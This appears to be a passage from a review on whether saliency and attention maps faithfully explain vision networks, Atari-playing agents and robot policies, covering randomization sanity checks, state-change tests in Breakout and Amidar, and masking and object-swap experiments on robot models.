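Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that explains what the network learned should then change. Maps based on simple gradients changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which Hundal and colleagues later used. But Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps as before. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

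In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image, such as the strokes of a handwritten digit.

Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch changed greatly when its weights were randomized. This rules out the possibility that the maps only trace edges in the image regardless of what the model learned, but a map can depend on the learned weights and still highlight something that didn't cause the model's output.

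Choosing a saliency method because its maps look sensible is also risky. Guo and colleagues excluded gradient-based maps from their comparison of human and machine attention, partly because such maps can highlight places with no relevant object. This is understandable, since gradient maps are often hard to interpret. But if an agent relies on a false cue in a place with no relevant object, a method that never highlights such places could not reveal it.

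In vision transformers, attention weights contain some information about which parts of an image matter, but other methods identify them better. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) compared four kinds of map by removing an image's 196 patches one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse. If a map is good, the network should do much worse when the most important patches are removed first. Attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers to account for the mixing of information between patches, had the smallest difference between the two orders on all three datasets. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the difference was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the best method.

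### Moving the tunnel and changing the score

Even when a map correctly shows that an object matters, it doesn't show how the agent uses that object. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed research that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. It found 46 claims in 11 papers, and 40 of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Researchers had backed up only three of the 46 with further experiments.

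Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations in versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them change the game's state. Changing the state produces a normal-looking screen, whereas blurring does not.

In Breakout, a player can knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it to the top. The agent's saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. If so, the map should still highlight the tunnel after it moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency grew stronger for shifts in one direction and weaker for shifts in the other, so it depended partly on where the tunnel was.

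In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes made the agent play worse to different degrees, often because its character died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but it gave almost no indication of which changes would do the most harm.

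The third explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies. Across 1,000 frames, an enemy's saliency was only weakly related to its distance from the agent, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect on their saliency.

These tests cover one learning algorithm and two games, and Atrey and colleagues call their choice of agent arbitrary. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but cannot confirm them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reaches much the same conclusion about attention weights in transformers.

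### Blurring and masking robot images

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a blur test to $\pi_{0.5}$ on simulated robot tasks. They blurred about 30% of the image patches at random, measured how much the predicted movement changed, and repeated this 100 times. A patch's score is the average change over the trials in which it was blurred. Blurring many patches together helps find cues that can replace each other. If either of two lit lamps is enough to make the model close the gripper, blurring one changes nothing, but about nine of the 100 trials would blur both.

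The researchers then calculated what share of the most influential patches showed irrelevant things, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. Across 41 tasks, the robot succeeded less often when this share was higher, with a correlation of −0.77. The irrelevant patches may not have caused the failures, because some tasks were unfamiliar, which could both lower success and make the policy react to more of the scene. The correlation is also the strongest of five that the researchers calculated with different cut-offs for "most influential".

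They also altered the irrelevant areas and checked whether larger changes in the map went with larger changes in movement. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the blur scores and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights. The blur scores have a built-in advantage because they are calculated from changes in movement. They are also slow to compute, taking 5.2 seconds per decision compared with 0.08 seconds for running the policy.

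The result of such a test can depend heavily on how researchers hide part of the image. In one set of tasks, Shi and colleagues found that OpenVLA's most attended patch was on the robot or a task object 96% of the time. They then covered different parts of the image in that set and three others.

| What they covered, and how | Drop in success, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Drop in success, OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
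| Target object, background colour | 76 points | 48 points |
| Target object, mosaic | 29 points | 14 points |
| Everything but the robot and task objects, black | 25 points | 30 points |
| Everything but the robot and task objects, mosaic | 8 points | 3 points |

Both policies clearly need the target object. Their failure with the black background suggests that they also need the rest of the scene, but the mosaic suggests that they barely do. The mosaic preserves the rough layout of the table, which may be all they use. The policies may also have failed with the black background because it looks unlike anything in training.

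### Changing the cup, then the lamp

A realistic change to the scene avoids this problem. To test the robot with the cup and the lamp, a researcher can move only the cup, then put it back and switch the lamp. If the map highlights only the cup, there are four possible results.

| Moving the cup changes the action | Switching the lamp changes the action | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The robot uses the cup, as the map suggests |
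| Yes | Yes | It uses both, so the map is incomplete |
| No | Yes | The map highlights the wrong object |
| No | No | It uses neither, and may be repeating a fixed movement |

The last case is possible. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which a VLA policy moved along a similar path even when its images were completely masked. Such a policy still has an attention map. The type of change also matters. Moving the cup should redirect the arm, but changing its colour should not, unless the instruction mentions the colour.

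*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses this kind of design for robot policies. It swaps the positions of two objects, changes which one the instruction names, or does both. Doing both changes the target object but not the target's location, so the comparison separates a policy's choice of object from its choice of location. Such tests are still uncommon for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, notes that the field has relatively few methods for finding what would have to change for an agent to act differently.

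Some attention-guidance studies come close to the full test, which alters both marked and irrelevant objects and checks whether the agent's actions change. EXPAND's invariance penalty covers changes to irrelevant objects, but the method does not alter the marked objects in the same way. The contrastive driving method of Biswas and colleagues covers both kinds of change, but it compares the network's internal features instead of its actions.

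*ActGaze* (2026) reverses the usual order. It first measures which parts of an image affect a robot's actions, then uses the result to teach the robot where to look. But if the policy it measures already relies on the lamp, the lamp could end up in the target map.

The confounded Atari experiments compare agents trained with and without the extra symbol. Changing the symbol while a trained agent plays would show more directly whether the agent uses it. For robots, GazeAct's trials with changed scenes come closest to such a test, but they mix several kinds of change and record whether the robot succeeded. Making one change at a time and recording where the arm went, for robots trained with and without the gaze loss, would show whether training on human gaze had altered which parts of the scene the robot uses.
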